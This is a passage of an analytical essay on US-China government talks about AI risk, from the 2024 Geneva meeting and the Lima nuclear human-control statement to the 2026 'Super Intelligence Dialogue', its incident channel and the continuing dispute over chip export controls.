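People who had sat in on the Geneva talks first described them in detail two years later. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, published by the Los Angeles Times in May 2026, days before President Donald Trump went to Beijing, included the recollections of four of them. They said the American delegation had arrived with high hopes and soon lost them. The Chinese officials dismissed as academic the American fears of runaway AI, meaning systems that escape human control, and quickly turned to export controls. Sullivan, who was not in the delegation, told the newspaper that the Chinese "naturally" see any American initiative to limit a capability "as being a trap".

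The recollection about export controls is easy to believe, because China's own account of Geneva included its protest against American "restrictions and repression". The high hopes are harder to believe, since American officials had told reporters beforehand to expect no deliverables. The officials may have privately hoped for more than they promised, or the four may remember the meeting less kindly because so little followed it. The newspaper does not give the four's names or nationalities, but they describe the meeting from the American side.

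The Japan Times (2024) gave a more positive account nine days after the meeting. It reported that roughly nine officials from each side talked for seven hours in a Geneva hotel and stressed a shared desire to prevent disasters such as a nuclear war started by a computer.

Sullivan said that the Chinese found American talk of "misalignment and loss of control" rather abstract, because China was mostly putting AI to work in particular industries. (Misaligned systems pursue goals that their developers did not intend.) Chinese officials may have thought runaway AI far-fetched and still worried about accidental nuclear war. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubted that the Chinese were so uninterested in the most powerful systems or so ignorant of their risks. He told the Los Angeles Times that China had fallen behind because it lacked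 computing power, not by choice. If Remler is right, some of the indifference that Chinese officials showed in Geneva may have been a bargaining position.

### The view from China

No Chinese delegate appears to have spoken publicly about what happened at the Geneva meeting. The closest thing to a Chinese account is Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by three research assistants there. They repeat the official description of the meeting and do not mention a quarrel over export controls, but they call the chip dispute a "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in AI dialogues.

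Delegates who thought this in 2024 would have seen export controls as relevant to the talks, because they would have wanted to know whether a government withholding chips from China had the same purpose in proposing to discuss safety. Such suspicion was still common in 2026. Before Xi visited Washington that September, Chinese state media and commentators said that the Americans wanted AI talks because they feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). This gives some support to Sullivan's remark about a trap, although what commentators said in 2026 is weak evidence of what the delegates thought in 2024.

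Sullivan said Xi and Wang had accepted in private that AI required some cooperation and had authorised the talks, and he did not think they had been insincere. But they felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected "a longer-term process". That fits Beijing's use of the word "mechanism" after Bangkok. If Beijing expected many rounds, it had little reason to concede anything in the first.

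### Did the Americans face the wrong people?

Another explanation for the poor result, published by two American think tanks, is that the two sides sent different kinds of experts. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, a Carnegie commentary, wrote that the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, published by Brookings, called the meeting a "mismatch" for the same reason and said the mismatch had caused the discussion to turn to politics and trade.

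The official lists of delegates support only part of this. A diplomat led the Chinese side, but he brought officials from four technical agencies. The Americans' leaders, Chhabra and Center, worked on technology policy, which does not make them technical experts. The lists do not show who spoke or how much the Chinese agencies' representatives knew about advanced AI, so the diplomats may still have dominated. But China would probably have raised the export controls whoever it sent, because Xi had complained about them at Woodside.

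Singer also wrote that the two sides had "expected to have different conversations about AI". This is the better explanation, because both governments had announced their different agendas before the meeting. More Chinese engineers would have helped the two sides discuss safety tests, but only new instructions from Beijing would have kept the Chinese delegation from raising chips.

MacCarthy and Schonander also state that the Geneva meeting "focused on AI military applications", but neither official account mentions military uses, and neither delegation list includes a defence ministry. Keaten and Chan summarised the talks as covering AI's risks and ways to manage them. Military uses probably came up, given the Japan Times report about nuclear war, but there is no good evidence that they were the main subject.

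### The missing second round

After Sullivan's visit to Beijing in August 2024, only China reported an agreement to hold a second round of AI talks, and it gave no date.

There is no record that the second round took place before Biden left office on 20 January 2025. Scholars at Fudan University write that the "scheduled" round never reached the agenda after Trump's return, which left the dialogue at a standstill. "Scheduled" is too strong for a meeting without a public date, and the Trump administration was responsible for only part of the gap. Biden's officials also held no second meeting in their last eight months in office after Geneva, five of which followed Sullivan's visit to Beijing.

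Sullivan said that during the transition he had told Trump's team to "pick up that dialogue", but that they "didn't seem particularly interested in it". This is his account of a conversation with political opponents, but the long gap that followed is consistent with it. A more willing administration might have held a second round in 2025, though it might not have gone better than the first.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

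Biden and Xi reached one public understanding on AI before Biden left office. At their November 2024 meeting in Lima, Peru, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) called this the leaders' "first substantive joint statement" on the dangers of AI to national security, though he granted that it might sound like "diplomatic low-hanging fruit".

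The statement is narrower than some descriptions of it. According to the Los Angeles Times, the two sides agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. But command and control also includes the sensors that warn of an attack and the networks that carry orders. A government could use AI in those systems and still leave the decision to use the weapons to a person. MacCarthy and Schonander add that neither country made its restraint depend on the other's. In their view, the governments negotiated when and where to announce a policy each already favoured for its own reasons.

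There is little evidence that the AI dialogue produced the Lima statement. If the Japan Times is right, the delegates in Geneva discussed the danger six months earlier and found that they shared it. Sullivan called the statement "a breaking of the seal that we could actually do something on AI" and immediately added that he had urged Trump's team to continue the dialogue, but he did not say that the Geneva delegates had drafted the statement or prepared the way for it. According to the Fudan paper, observers took the statement as a sign that the dialogue could extend to wider strategic questions, but this was a hope about later rounds and not a claim about what the first had achieved.

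The Lima statement could easily have happened without the Geneva talks. Washington was already pressing China for such a pledge before Geneva. Sullivan and Wang could have settled the wording through the strategic channel, or the presidents' staff could have done so while preparing the summit. Geneva may have helped by showing the Americans that the Chinese would discuss the subject.

### Why the talks resumed

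A new AI model was probably the main reason for the revival in 2026. On 7 April the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws, and that the company would not release the model publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was alarmed after meeting the heads of large American banks about the banks' weaknesses, the Los Angeles Times reported, and officials in both capitals began quietly exploring an emergency channel. Sullivan said that the Trump administration's attitude had "all changed in the past few weeks".

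Chinese researchers had also moved closer to the American view of the risks. Singer pointed out that Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had said the lab's results were similar to his company's. He concluded that the recognition of such risks was "no longer one-sided". Any effect of the Geneva meeting is hard to separate from these changes. A different administration and a different lead official reopened the subject, after a technical shock that nobody in Bangkok had foreseen. The Geneva meeting may have made it easier to return to the idea, but the shock gave officials a more immediate reason to revive the talks.

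Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in mid-May. The public accounts differed much as they had after Bangkok. Trump said they had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails", according to the Fudan paper. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said four days after the visit that the presidents had "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). But this time a US official, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, was almost as firm as the Chinese. He said during the visit that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices, to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as criminals and terrorists.

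The first exchange followed on 20 September in New York, during trade talks led by Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI part in a single sentence. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that four days later China's commerce ministry described the exchange as the two countries' "first dialogue" on AI under their economic and trade consultation mechanism. Beijing had thus placed the AI talks under a new mechanism and restarted its count, leaving out the earlier government dialogue.

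Xi's state visit to Washington that week made the talks more formal. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the two countries agreed to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the "next round" in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", or SI Dialogue, and said it would meet by November. The White House also said that the presidents had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Xinhua's report kept the old term.

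### How the new design differs

| | Bangkok and Geneva, 2024 | Talks under Trump, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American lead | White House and State Department technology officials | The treasury secretary |
| Chinese lead | The head of a foreign ministry department | A vice-premier |
| Setting | A separate meeting on AI | Trade talks in September, then the SI Dialogue |
| Model testing | The Americans planned to describe their own requirements | Both sides expected to exchange best practices |
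| Serious incidents | No announced arrangement | A direct channel, agreed but not publicly explained |

The largest difference from 2024 is Treasury's role. The Americans tried to keep trade out of the AI dialogue that year, whereas Bessent handled both in 2026. One advantage is that Bessent and He are far more senior than the officials who led the Geneva talks. Another is that China can complain about chips in the trade sessions, which might leave more time for AI in the AI sessions.

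The danger is that AI safety and chip controls become a single bargain. Singer opposed any deal that eased the controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, and wrote that such a deal had been "rejected in 2024". Neither government's account of the Geneva talks mentions such an offer. MacCarthy and Schonander also wanted to keep export controls out of the talks. They preferred that specialists regularly exchange information rather than negotiate, and that each side adopt safety measures for its own reasons.

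The plans for model testing come close to that advice. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is more specific than anything either government published about the agenda in Bangkok, but exchanging practices would not require either side to adopt the other's. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, the article noted.

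The incident channel is the newest part of the design. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and Wang already wanted something like a "red phone" for AI emergencies at the time of the Woodside summit, but its official texts mention only talks. Bessent said each side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. Neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). These details matter because a government has obvious reasons to delay telling its main rival about a failure by one of its own companies.

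The dispute over chips continued. The Trump administration had allowed licensed sales of Nvidia's H200, a second-tier AI chip, which Bessent said China was ordering in small numbers while it built up its own industry. But on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese companies can rent. Reuters reported this in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026).

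### November 2026

As of 5 December 2026, no public record shows that the November round of the SI Dialogue took place. EconoTimes still described it as due on 17 November. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen summit two days later does not mention a round, nor does the Reuters report of Bessent's interview after he returned. Officials may have met quietly, or the two governments may have treated the presidents' conversation as enough. But China had publicised the September exchange within a day, so the round was more likely delayed.

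On 20 November, Bessent told the business channel CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans "should always be involved" in military decisions made with AI. If so, the understanding goes well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. How far beyond is unclear, because Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" but later in the interview said only that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. The second version would not rule out a weapon that selects its own targets once a commander has ordered the attack.

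The Chinese account is weaker. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication on AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua presented this as Xi's proposal and did not report an agreement or mention military decisions. This reversed the pattern of Bangkok, where the Chinese claimed an agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the principle would work. Xi may well have accepted it at the meeting, but so far only Bessent has said so.
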